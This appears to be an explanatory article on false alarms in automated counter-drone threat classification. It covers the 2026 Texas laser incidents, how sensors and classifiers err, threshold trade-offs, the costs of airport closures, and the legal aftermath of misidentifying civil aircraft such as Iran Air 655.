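# False alarms in automated threat classification: costs, confidence thresholds, self-audit and human review when lawful aircraft are flagged

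## How automated systems label an aircraft a threat, and what a false alarm is

A counter-drone system uses sensors and software, and sometimes weapons or jammers, to find drones and stop them. Military bases, airports and border forces run these systems because small drones are cheap, hard to see and able to carry cameras, drugs or explosives. Many of the systems include a threat classifier, which is software that gives each detected object a label such as threat, non-threat or unknown, usually with a score between 0 and 1. A false alarm is a non-threat labelled "threat". The object may be a bird, a balloon or a lawful aircraft, meaning a crewed or uncrewed aircraft that flies with whatever permission it needs. Mislabelling a lawful aircraft can lead to the loss of the owner's drone or, at worst, put a crew in danger.

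### Two laser firings in Texas

According to most press accounts, US forces twice aimed a laser at something harmless near the Mexican border within about two weeks in February 2026. Both times they used the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, a 20-kilowatt weapon mounted on a vehicle, according to Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026).

The El Paso firing took place near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside the city's international airport. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers fired a laser on loan from the Pentagon at what they believed was a Mexican cartel's drone. The object now appears to have been a mylar party balloon, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the airspace over El Paso closed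 for ten days, but it lifted the order after about eight hours. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away.

The balloon was only part of the reason the airport closed. In *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*, Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues traced the closure to a dispute between the Pentagon and the FAA. The Pentagon wanted to use the laser before a 20 February meeting at which the two agencies were to review the risk to civil flights. Firing at a real cartel drone without the FAA's agreement would have raised the same concern about passing airliners.

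Accounts still differ on what the laser hit. NPR reported one balloon, while one of CNN's sources, in the report by Muntean and colleagues, counted four. Two weeks later, the Associated Press wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* that the shot had hit nothing. DroneXL, a trade news site that compared the early accounts, relayed a CBS report of at least one balloon, along with one official's claim that the military had also disabled at least one real cartel drone. Accounts also differ on who fired. Two of CNN's sources named CBP, while a US official in Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after suspecting drone* said the military had shot down the balloon after first assessing it as a possible foreign drone.

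Publicly, however, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FAA and the Pentagon had acted against a cartel drone incursion and that the danger was over. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said this was "not what we in Congress have been told", NPR reported. The balloon account has more support because officials gave it to several newsrooms, but they spoke anonymously and may have been the same few people. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico was still pressing for an official report, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026).

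There is less doubt about what happened at Fort Hancock, a small town about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, where the military used the laser to shoot down a drone. Members of Congress disclosed that the drone belonged to CBP. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA acknowledged only acting against a "seemingly threatening" unmanned aircraft in military airspace. Slayton (2026), in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*, noted that the statement named neither the drone's origin nor the weapon. CBP had not told the Pentagon that its aircraft would be in the area, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. Reports differ on the date. CBS News and Reuters' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* put the shot on Wednesday 25 February, while the Associated Press put it on Thursday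 26 February. The FAA closed more airspace around the town, this time without affecting commercial flights.

No official in these reports explained whether software or a person first called either object a threat, so the incidents show what kind of mistake occurred but not which part of the system made it.

The agencies' first joint remedy was to test the laser's safety. *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (Ding, 2026) reported trials on 7 and 8 March at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where testers fired the laser at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 from various distances. According to Military Times, they concluded that the automatic shutoff reliably prevents unsafe firing and that, if it failed, the beam could not do catastrophic damage to an aircraft at the far limit of its effective range, let alone to one at cruising altitude. The FAA cleared the laser for use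 on 10 April, as Demirjian reported in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*. These findings concern the safety of an airliner that strays into the beam, not whether a target has been correctly classified as a threat, which is what went wrong at Fort Hancock and probably at El Paso.

On 25 and 26 August, a border task force used the laser to disable three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, according to Corpi's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). By 7 September the total had reached 11, and military officials claimed that the number of drones probing that part of the border had fallen by roughly 75%, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026). The claim covers less than two weeks and comes from the weapon's operators. In November, five federal departments signed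 a memorandum on testing and deploying counter-drone systems, under which the FAA is to review the safety of proposed systems. The departments did not publish its text, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026).

### From a sensor reading to a response

A system typically works through five stages: detection, tracking, classification, a judgement of intent, and a response. An error at one stage passes to the next, and later stages may have no way to detect it.

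In detection, a sensor picks up an echo, a sound or a patch of light, and software decides whether it stands out from the background. Radar, which does much of this searching, sends out radio waves and measures the echoes to find an object's distance, direction and speed, even at night or through cloud. Small drones are hard to distinguish from birds because they reflect roughly as much energy. If engineers set a radar to ignore small, slow objects, it will also miss small, slow drones. Spinning rotors add a fast flutter to the frequency of the echo and beating wings add a slower one, so a good radar can often tell a drone from a gull at close range, but the flutter is faint and fades with distance. A balloon with a metal coating can return a strong echo for its size and has no wingbeat to distinguish it from a drone.

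Radio receivers passively detect the link between a drone and its pilot. With a library of known signals, they can often identify the make of drone and sometimes locate the pilot. A drone on a pre-programmed route may emit no radio signal, just like a bird or a party balloon, so the absence of a signal is weak evidence that an object isn't a drone. In a city, the receiver also has to separate the link from Wi-Fi and other traffic on the same frequencies. If a border agency and a smuggler buy the same model, the signals may look alike.

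Visible-light and thermal cameras can show an object's shape, which most people would want to see before agreeing to fire. They usually need radar to point them, because a lens with enough magnification covers only a small patch of sky. At long range the object fills only a few pixels, and a single camera can't measure distance directly, so a small drone nearby and a light aeroplane far away can look like the same dot. Microphones pick up the whine of rotors, even from behind trees, but usually only within a few hundred metres. Wind and traffic drown out the sound, and a petrol-driven tool or a light aeroplane's propeller can sound similar enough to mislead the software.

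Airliners and many light aeroplanes carry transponders, radio sets that transmit identity and altitude, and US rules require most registered drones to broadcast a separate short-range identification signal. A valid broadcast makes it easy to dismiss an object as a threat, although a hostile pilot can fake one. A missing broadcast is much weaker evidence of a threat than a valid one is of harmlessness, because some gliders and older light aircraft lawfully fly without a transponder, and US rules keep most small drones off the airliners' broadcast system to prevent congestion.

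Tracking software links successive readings into a track, which the system treats as one moving object. The software predicts where the object should be at the next sweep and adds the reading that fits best. When a bird crosses a drone's path, the software can swap their readings, and each object then continues under the other's label. Combining sensors carries a similar risk, because if the camera turns to the wrong object, the system attaches that object's picture to another object's radar track. A long track also provides evidence that a single reading can't. For example, a balloon drifts with the wind, so software with a good estimate of the wind at that height can check whether the object ever moves against it.

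A classifier uses a track's speed, turns, echo, radio signal and image to score each possible label. Classifiers usually learn from examples, and they perform poorly on objects missing from those examples. A classifier trained only on drones, birds and aeroplanes, with no "unknown" label, will mislabel a balloon as one of those three.

No sensor measures intent, so the system or its operator infers it from where the object is, where it is heading, what it carries and whether anyone has vouched for it. Context strongly affects this inference. The Texas Tribune reported that a Homeland Security official told Congress of more than 27,000 drone detections in the second half of 2024, all less than 1,600 feet from the border with Mexico. An officer who knows that figure will lean towards "cartel" on seeing any small object in the area, though the figure presumably rests on sensor detections and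 so includes any false alarms the sensors produced. A cartel drone and a border agency's surveillance drone could also be hard to tell apart from their movements alone. Henry Ziemer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Paso Airspace Shutdown Is ‘Case Study’ in Complexity of Counter-Drone Ops* that most cartel drones hover just outside US airspace to watch the border patrols, and the agency's drone may also hover near the border and watch the ground.

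The response can be as mild as continuing to watch the drone or calling whoever might own it. *Counter-Drone Technologies Are Evolving* (Jacob, 2026) groups the means of stopping a drone by force into radio jamming, directed energy such as lasers, and physical weapons such as missiles and nets. US law limits who may use them and requires the Pentagon and Homeland Security to coordinate with the FAA. DefenseScoop noted that jamming can also disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners.

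Automatic checks at this last stage may not catch a wrong label. AV, which makes the laser in the Texas incidents, gave five examples (reprinted in Military Times) of checks that the weapon runs when an operator presses the fire button. They cover whether the beam points away from protected zones, the internal subsystems are working within safe limits, the laser has locked on to a target, the safety interlocks are engaged, and the software's own safety checks have passed. None of the five examples covers what the target is, so a laser locked on to a party balloon would pass the targeting check.

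### Four outcomes and three kinds of error

Once someone has established what an object really was, a label of "threat" or "non-threat" falls into one of four outcomes.

| What the object was | Label: threat | Label: non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| A threat | Correct alarm | Miss |
| A non-threat | False alarm | Correct dismissal |

An "unknown" label fits none of the four outcomes until a person or a later reading resolves it. The outcome depends only on the label, not on what happens next. If officers near El Paso mistook a balloon for a drone and fired, that was a false alarm even if the beam missed, as the Associated Press account suggests.

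Filling in the table is hard because it requires knowing what each object really was. Counting all 11 drones that the military shot down in August and September as correct alarms, for example, would mean accepting the operators' own judgement that each was a threat, because the tally includes no independent check. Misses leave even less evidence. If the system classifies a smuggler's drone as a bird and nobody sees it land, the miss is recorded as a correct dismissal.

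An unauthorised aircraft may be harmless, such as one flown by a hobbyist who wanders into closed airspace. The Fort Hancock drone was in military airspace and CBP had not announced it, so labelling it "unauthorised" might have been defensible, but labelling it a "threat" was wrong. A system that uses a single label for both conditions will raise false alarms over paperwork failures.

False alarms come about in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

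In some false alarms there was no aircraft, and the system reacted to a bird, radar clutter or a drifting balloon. The El Paso incident is an example if the balloon accounts are right. Better sensing helps with this kind of error, for example by watching the object longer with a camera, comparing its movement with the wind, or including more balloons in the training examples.

In other cases, the system detects a real aircraft but mistakes its type. It might mistake a light aeroplane several miles away, without a transponder, for a much closer drone. This can be the most dangerous confusion, because an operator who believes nobody is on board may accept a response they would reject against a crewed aircraft. A reliable distance measurement would often expose the mistake, since distance and apparent size together give true size.

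Public accounts suggest that the military at Fort Hancock correctly identified the aircraft as a drone but misjudged what it was doing there. A sharper image might not have helped much unless it showed markings. The soldiers did not know that another agency, CBP, was flying in the area. When an aircraft is correctly identified but wrongly judged hostile or unauthorised, the main remedies are shared flight schedules, identification broadcasts and a staffed telephone line.

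### Why moving a threshold trades one error for another

A threshold is the classifier score that triggers a given response. The system raises an alarm for every track that scores at or above it. An invented example with ten tracks shows the effect of moving the threshold. Four are real threats, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40. The other six are harmless: a government drone whose operator told nobody about the flight (0.85), a party balloon (0.60), a surveyor's drone with permission (0.45), a light aeroplane (0.30), a gull (0.15) and an airliner (0.05).

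| Threshold (invented data) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the system flags no harmless objects but misses three of the four threats. At 0.35 it catches every threat but also flags the government drone, the balloon and the surveyor. Each step down the table catches one more threat and adds one more false alarm. Real scores would not produce such even steps, but with the scores fixed, a lower threshold can never produce fewer false alarms or more misses. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

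The trade-off exists because the scores of threats and non-threats overlap. Here the government drone scores higher than three of the four threats, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging it misses those three. New information can reduce the overlap. Suppose the drone's operator had announced the flight, and the classifier took this into account and scored the drone at 0.10. A threshold of 0.65 would then catch three of the four threats with no false alarms. Without the announcement, the same threshold would also have flagged the drone.

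## What a false alarm costs in money and disruption

A false alarm that nobody acts on takes a few minutes of an operator's attention. The large costs come from the response, which at an airport is usually to stop flights. Closing a runway costs about the same whether the object was a hostile drone or a party balloon, so closures for real or unexplained drones are fair evidence of what a false alarm would cost.

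### Who pays when flights stop

| Who pays | What they lose |
|---|---|
| Airlines | Fuel, fares, meals and hotels for passengers, crews and aircraft in the wrong place |
| Airport | Landing and passenger charges, some shop income |
| Passengers | Time, missed connections, anything nobody refunds |
| Emergency crews and patients | Longer journeys |
| Owner of the flagged aircraft | The aircraft, or the work it would have done |
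| Agency that responds | Staff time, equipment, later investigations and claims |

Dubai International Airport closed three times for drones in 2016, disrupting flights at Emirates, which has its hub there (Emirates, 2016). On 29 October, an 80-minute closure forced 22 arriving flights to divert, 11 of them Emirates flights. Those 11 returned to Dubai two to four hours late, two later flights also had to divert, and some departures waited for connecting passengers. More than 5,000 Emirates passengers were delayed. In September, a closure of only half an hour delayed 85 Emirates departures by an average of 40 minutes, or more than 57 hours in total. The airline estimated that each closure cost it "millions of dirhams" (a million dirhams is about $270,000).

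Those delays suggest that much of the cost arises after the runway reopens. Aircraft in the air can circle only as long as their fuel lasts. During a short pause at London's Heathrow in January 2026, a Swiss flight from Zurich circled for about half an hour and then diverted to Gatwick for lack of fuel, according to TRT Haber's *Heathrow Havalimanı'nda drone alarmı*. Counts of flights are easier to find than costs for the closures of 2025 and 2026. Schwartz counted roughly 100 disrupted flights and 20,000 passengers in a four-hour closure of Copenhagen Airport in *The Hidden Cost of Drone Incursions* (2025), though he was writing for a company that sells counter-drone equipment.

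Airlines don't bear all the losses from a false alarm. The El Paso closure diverted medical evacuation flights, and the harm depended on how ill the patients were. Owners of lawful drones can also lose work even when their own aircraft aren't under suspicion. After the Danish incidents of September 2025, the authorities banned all civilian drone flights until at least 3 October, according to Cooper (2025), writing for the law firm Wotton Kearney. A surveyor with drone jobs booked during the ban would have had to cancel them. The drone destroyed at Fort Hancock belonged to another federal agency, so taxpayers bore the loss, having also paid for the laser.

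### Gatwick, December 2018

Britain's most expensive drone alarm on record came from human witnesses, not software. They repeatedly reported drones near the runway at Gatwick, the country's second-busiest airport, between 19 and 21 December 2018. The resulting closure disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Published figures for its length range from 30 hours (BBC News, *Gatwick Airport drone attack*) to 36 hours (Cooper).

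Nobody has proved that there was a drone at Gatwick. Sussex Police received 129 reports, 109 of which it considered credible, including some from a pilot and from airport police. From witness statements the force concluded that at least two drones had flown, according to More Radio's *Police conclude two drones behind incursions at Gatwick Airport*. Soon after the closure, a senior detective, Jason Tingley, had told the BBC that there was no footage and "always a possibility" that there had been no drone, according to Newshub's *British police admit 'there may never have been a drone' at Gatwick* (2018). His chief constable, Giles York, then said he was "absolutely certain" that there had been one. York also conceded that the force's own drones, launched to look for the intruder, may have caused some confusion, according to ITV News' *Some Gatwick Airport drone sightings may have been police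 device* (2018). The police have never charged anyone. The alarm therefore remains unresolved, and it would be wrong to count it as proven false.

The cost is almost as uncertain. EasyJet, the largest airline at Gatwick, reported £5 million in lost revenue and £10 million spent on looking after 82,000 passengers, about £122 each. The Independent's *Gatwick drone disruption cost over £50m* assumed that other airlines had proportionate losses and estimated £35 million to £40 million for all airlines combined. It added at least £15 million for the airport, and perhaps twice that, for a total of £50 million to £70 million. Detrick (2019), in *Gatwick’s December Drone Closure Cost Airlines $64.5 million*, repeated the £50 million figure as the cost to airlines alone.

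Later reports put the airport's loss at only £1.4 million, according to *Estimating the costs for the airport operator and airlines* (Wendt, Voltes-Dorta and Suau-Sanchez, 2020). Replacing the £15 million with that figure lowers the total to between £36 million and £41 million. The estimate for all airlines is also shaky because it is extrapolated from easyJet's costs. EasyJet cancelled more than 400 of the roughly 1,000 flights, and scaling up by flights gives about the Independent's figure. But easyJet accounted for 82,000 of the 140,000 passengers, and scaling up by passengers gives only about £26 million. A Gatwick spokesperson gave an even lower estimate of £20 million for the airport and airlines together, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 steps to prevent the next Gatwick incident*. That estimate covers lost revenue, so it presumably leaves out the hotels and meals that made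 up two-thirds of easyJet's bill.

According to Airscope's *Gatwick drone investigation costs almost double*, Sussex Police put the cost of its operation and investigation at £790,000, although it had earlier given a figure of £886,210 in reply to a freedom-of-information request. The force also paid £200,000 to settle with a couple it had wrongly arrested, Guernsey Press' *What happened during the Gatwick Airport drone incident?* (2021) reported.

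Police grouped the sightings into 12 spells, each lasting between seven and 45 minutes. Together these spells lasted nine hours at most, but the airport was shut for at least 30. For most of the closure, nobody was reporting a drone, and the airport stayed shut because it could not confirm that the sky was clear.

### A simulated closure at Frankfurt

Wendt and colleagues studied whether a counter-drone system would be worth its price to Frankfurt Airport. They took real flight schedules and bookings for the days before and after Christmas 2017, covering about 1.1 million passengers, and simulated shutdowns of 6, 18, 24 and 48 hours, each starting at 6 pm on 19 December.

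The program went through the passengers whose flights were due to leave during the closure, in order of departure time, and looked for the next flight with a free seat to the same destination. In the central case, passengers could use any airline in the same alliance as their own, and the full-service airlines added 10% more seats after reopening. The program offered Germans on domestic trips a train first. Half of the Germans flying abroad lived nearby and went home after three hours, while everyone else waited in or around the terminal. Passengers kept turning up for their flights because a drone closure can end at any moment.

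The airlines' costs depended on the waiting times. Each passenger received a €4.50 voucher every two or three hours, €25 a day for meals and about €54 a night for a hotel. If the total exceeded the average ticket price, the airline refunded the ticket instead. The airport lost its landing, passenger and security charges.

| Length of closure | Airport's loss | Airlines' costs | Both, per minute |
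|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | €0.35 million | €2.3 million | €7,300 |
| 18 hours | €1.1 million | €6.3 million | €6,800 |
| 24 hours | €1.7 million | €11.1 million | €8,900 |
| 48 hours | €3.3 million | €34.3 million | €13,000 |

The figures in the last column come from dividing Wendt and colleagues' totals. They rise on the second day because passengers build up in the terminals. By the second evening of the longest closure, almost 111,000 passengers were there, and more than a quarter of those affected did not get a seat within the week after reopening. Airlines bore about 91% of the combined cost.

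Wendt and colleagues call their totals a lower bound. They left out the cost of moving crews and aircraft, the care of passengers stranded at other airports, and any lasting rise in insurance premiums. Frankfurt also recovers more easily than most airports, since Lufthansa has a second hub at Munich and the terminal has a long-distance railway station beneath it. Other assumptions push the estimate up. The simulated closure falls in a holiday peak, and the airlines pay for hotel rooms where a real airport might put out camp beds. The figures are also little help in estimating the cost of a 20-minute stop at midday, because even the shortest simulated closure ran past the airport's night curfew and forced passengers to stay over.

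The simulation leaves out the cost of passengers' time, although the average delay in the 48-hour case was nearly 75 hours. European law usually entitles passengers to cash compensation for a long delay or a cancellation, but airlines need not pay it in "extraordinary circumstances". Britain's aviation regulator classed the Gatwick closure as such a case. Airlines still had to provide food and accommodation, but passengers bore their remaining losses.

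On these numbers, one counter-drone system at €2.9 million would cost the airport less than a single 48-hour closure. Two systems, which Wendt and colleagues thought more realistic for an airport of Frankfurt's size, would pay for themselves after about 90 hours of closure. This assumes the equipment would prevent all of those hours. Wendt and colleagues did not model the extra closures a detector would cause if it raised false alarms itself.

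### Where "$100,000 a minute" comes from

Sellers of counter-drone equipment often quote a much higher cost. SkySafe's sales leaflet *Airports under Threat* says one drone incursion can cost an airport up to $100,000 a minute. The figure dates back at least to Dubai in 2017. In Arabian Business' *Shutting down Dubai International Airport due to a drone*, Essa Al Hashmi, an official at the United Arab Emirates' standards authority, said each minute of closure was "roughly estimated" to cost 350,000 dirhams, or $95,368. The authority's director general gave the same figure in What's On's *Flying a drone into airport airspace costs the government Dhs350,000 a minute*. Neither article explains how the figure was calculated. Arabian Business treated it as a loss to airports and What's On as a cost to the government. The authority was also introducing new drone rules at the time, which gave it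 a reason to stress the cost of breaking them.

Another Dubai official, Michael Rudolph of the city's civil aviation authority, calculated that the June 2016 closure could cost Dubai ten times as much, at $1 million a minute or about $69 million in total, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The airport's chief executive said only that the closure had probably cost the emirate's economy "millions of dollars", as Zawya (2016) reported. That fits the lower rate better, since 69 minutes at $95,368 a minute comes to about $6.6 million. In 2026 BusinessNow applied the higher figure to the shutdown of Dubai's airports during attacks in the Gulf, when the threat was real.

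As a rough check, at $100,000 a minute the 33-hour closure of Gatwick would have cost $198 million. That is about three times the $64.5 million that Detrick reported, and even further above the lower estimates. The per-minute figure is best treated as an official's guess about one very busy hub. It has no support as an estimate for airports in general, and anyone using it to justify buying equipment should be asked for the airport's own accounts.

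### False collision warnings near Washington

Protective equipment can also do harm even when no airport closes. Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of air traffic controllers. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and warns the crew if one is on a collision course. The most urgent warning, a resolution advisory, is an instruction to climb or descend immediately.

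On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan Washington National Airport received warnings about aircraft that were not there, and some broke off their landings. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone technology on the same radio band as the warning system. He said the interference had affected at least a dozen flights and that the FAA had warned both agencies not to use the band. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed his account.

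A letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), also signed by the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, gives more detail from an FAA briefing. In the first week of March there were ten false resolution advisories and three aborted landings, and Coast Guard aircraft were among those affected. The FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the warnings to a Secret Service system at a nearby military site. It had approved the system for certain frequencies, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits. The FAA also received no notice that the system was on.

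The Secret Service denied involvement, and an investigation was still open in April, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The spectrum analysis makes the denial hard to accept, though the public knows of that analysis only through the letter. It is also unclear whether the operators were running a test or responding to a suspected drone, since the government was asked that question in the letter.

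An aborted landing burns some extra fuel and takes a few more minutes. The risk of an accident is more serious, because a pilot who climbs away from an imaginary aircraft may climb towards a real one. Repeated false warnings may also make crews slower to obey a genuine one. This interference can occur whether or not the target is a threat. If a system transmits only when someone responds to an alarm, each false alarm exposes passing aircraft to the risk for no benefit. If it transmits all the time, better classification will not reduce the exposure, and the remedy is to change the frequencies and filters.

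### What faster verification is worth

Suppose an airport closes for 45 minutes six times a year because of false alarms, and each minute costs the airport, airlines and passengers a combined $20,000. These figures are invented. The yearly cost is 6 × 45 × $20,000, or $5.4 million. If a camera or a second radar could show within ten minutes that nothing was there, the cost would fall to $1.2 million, saving $4.2 million a year.

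That calculation assumes that every minute costs the same. The Dubai closures suggest otherwise, because some of the cost arises as soon as flights start to divert. If $300,000 of the $900,000 cost of each closure arose at once and the other $600,000 built up evenly over the 45 minutes, reopening after ten minutes would save about $467,000 per closure, or $2.8 million a year. An airport that used the simpler calculation would overestimate the value of the verification equipment by half.

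A ten-minute limit is ambitious. Wendt and colleagues describe an initial closure of 30 minutes as the standard reaction, because most drones on sale can't stay up that long. An airport that follows this practice doesn't need evidence that there was ever a drone. To reopen sooner, it needs a sensor it trusts. On one later occasion at Gatwick, a crew reported a drone passing within 40 feet of their airliner, and controllers resumed flights after about 19 minutes on radar evidence that it had gone, according to DroneDJ. In the invented example, if every minute of closure cost the same, a 19-minute limit would save about $3.1 million.

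The saving from verifying an alarm must also outweigh the risk that the verification is wrong. If a camera operator fails to find a real drone, the runway may reopen with the drone still overhead, even though the original alarm was correct.

### Does the agency that raises the alarm pay enough of the cost?

Critics of over-cautious alarms can point out that the organisations responsible for them pay little of the cost. In the Frankfurt simulation, the airport paid about 9% of the cost of a 48-hour closure. At British airports, the airport always decides whether to close the runway to arrivals, according to *Drone disruption at Gatwick* (2017), an account by NATS, the company that manages much of Britain's air traffic. A police force or military unit that reports a drone pays even less than the airport, since its costs are mostly its own staff and equipment. Economists would expect anyone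 who pays so small a share to raise the alarm on weaker evidence than if they had to pay the full cost.

The usual reply is that the agency bears the blame for a miss. If an airliner hits a drone that an officer had dismissed, investigators will want to know why the officer dismissed it. Cooper adds that airport operators have a legal duty to suspend flights when conditions are unsafe. Emirates called closing the airspace "the right thing to do", which is useful evidence because each closure cost the airline millions of dirhams. But it was talking about drones it believed were real, and in the same statement it asked the authorities to consider installing drone detectors at the airport.

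The reply explains why an agency would be careful, but it doesn't show that the agency raises the right number of alarms. The agency is pushed towards more alarms because it fears blame for a miss and because others pay for false ones. Its decision depends on how the costs it bears itself compare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a false closure costs everyone together $900,000 and a miss costs $90 million, which is 100 times as much. An agency that bears a tenth of each cost still faces a ratio of 100 to 1, so it has no reason to decide differently from someone who pays for everything. If it bears a tenth of the cost of a miss but only a thousandth of the cost of a false closure, a miss costs it 10,000 times as much, and it will want to close the runway on very slight evidence.

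So the critics need to show that agencies avoid more of the consequences of false alarms than of misses. That seems likely for a police force, which would face a public inquiry after a crash but never has to reimburse airlines such as easyJet for their losses. It is less clear for an airport, which loses some income whenever it closes. The cases here don't show whether the critics are right, because none of them allows a comparison between agencies that do the same job but bear different shares of the consequences.

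Charging agencies for each false closure would be risky, because an agency that the law or a confused chain of command protects from the consequences of a miss could become too slow to act. Wendt and colleagues suggest that airports and airlines share the cost of counter-drone systems, since airlines have most to gain. In the 48-hour closure they analysed, Lufthansa bore about 54% of the airlines' costs. The same arrangement could pay for cameras and radar that let an airport reopen sooner, without pressing anyone to ignore a possible drone.

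## Legal consequences of treating a lawful aircraft as a threat

Courts and legislatures often forgive someone who wrongly judges an aircraft to be a threat, especially in combat. Legal systems differ on whether the state, the manufacturer, the aircraft's operator or the victim should bear the resulting loss.

### The treaty rule on civil aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, originally had no express ban on shooting at civil aircraft. Governments agreed to add one in May 1984, eight months after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and killed all 269 people on board. The *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984), from the UN civil aviation agency ICAO, contains the new Article 3 bis. Under the article, states "must refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft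 in flight" and, if they intercept one, must not endanger the aircraft or the people on board. The amendment took effect in 1998, after 102 states had ratified it.

A state may still order a civil aircraft to land if it is flying over the state's territory without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think someone is using it for a purpose contrary to the convention. The state must publish its interception rules, and the aircraft must obey the order. This procedure works best when the pilot can see an escorting fighter or hear a radio call, and the remote pilot of a small drone may be able to do neither.

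The article doesn't define "weapons", so it is unclear whether a radio jammer or a net counts as one. It also preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence against an armed attack. A state that wrongly believes an airliner is attacking will claim self-defence, and the article doesn't settle whether a sincere but false belief is enough to justify that claim.

Whether Article 3 bis protects drones is also uncertain. The ban covers civil aircraft without requiring anyone to be on board, and Article 8 of the convention treats a pilotless aircraft as an aircraft. On that reading, a surveyor's drone has the same protection from weapons as an airliner. But the protocol's preamble gives the safety of people on board as a reason for the ban, and states that bring down intruding civil drones rarely face complaints under the article. Many lawyers think the article protects only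 foreign aircraft, because treaties mostly govern how states treat one another.

Article 3 bis does not protect all lawful aircraft. Article 3(a), in the text published by the Philippine Judiciary, limits the convention to civil aircraft, and the next paragraph classes aircraft in military, customs and police service as state aircraft. Article 3 bis therefore did not protect the border agency's drone at Fort Hancock. The United States had not ratified the amendment when its Justice Department reviewed the rule in 1994, so an American drone owner would look first to domestic law in any case.

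### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

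The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system that can track many objects at once. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. The system could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do this themselves.

The crew's first error came from a device that queries an aircraft's transponder by radio and displays the code it sends back. The airliner sent a civil code throughout its flight. An operator selected its track at take-off, but his device kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. The device probably picked up a code from a military aircraft on the ground, in weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The operator announced that the airliner was an F-14. The code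 his device had picked up appeared only briefly, in the first minutes of the flight.

The second error concerned altitude. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily, reaching about 12,950 feet when the ship launched its first missile, but several crew members remembered it at about 7,800 feet, and some thought it was descending. One petty officer repeatedly reported a descent, eventually shouting. The investigators thought he might have confused distance with altitude on his display. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit what he saw to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own display.

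The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The airliner's pilot did not answer the ship's warnings, but according to the inquiry, the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling, and the pilot was probably not listening on the emergency frequency. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

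Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 report the track would have kept its earlier label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, correcting the report would not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

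All three nevertheless considered the captain's decision reasonable given what he had heard, and the inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct by any US Navy personnel. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the descent reports, but the Defense Secretary ordered it withdrawn. Because the US military was investigating itself, its verdict on blame warrants caution. Its technical findings are more credible because they contradicted its own crew's testimony.

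Relatives of some of the dead sued the US government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of both claims. It rejected the argument that judges could not hear such a case, since the families wanted only money and courts had reviewed military decisions before. But nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many negligence claims but excludes those arising from combatant activities in time of war, and the court held that this exclusion covered the undeclared naval conflict with Iran. The court read the same exclusion into a separate law on claims involving public vessels.

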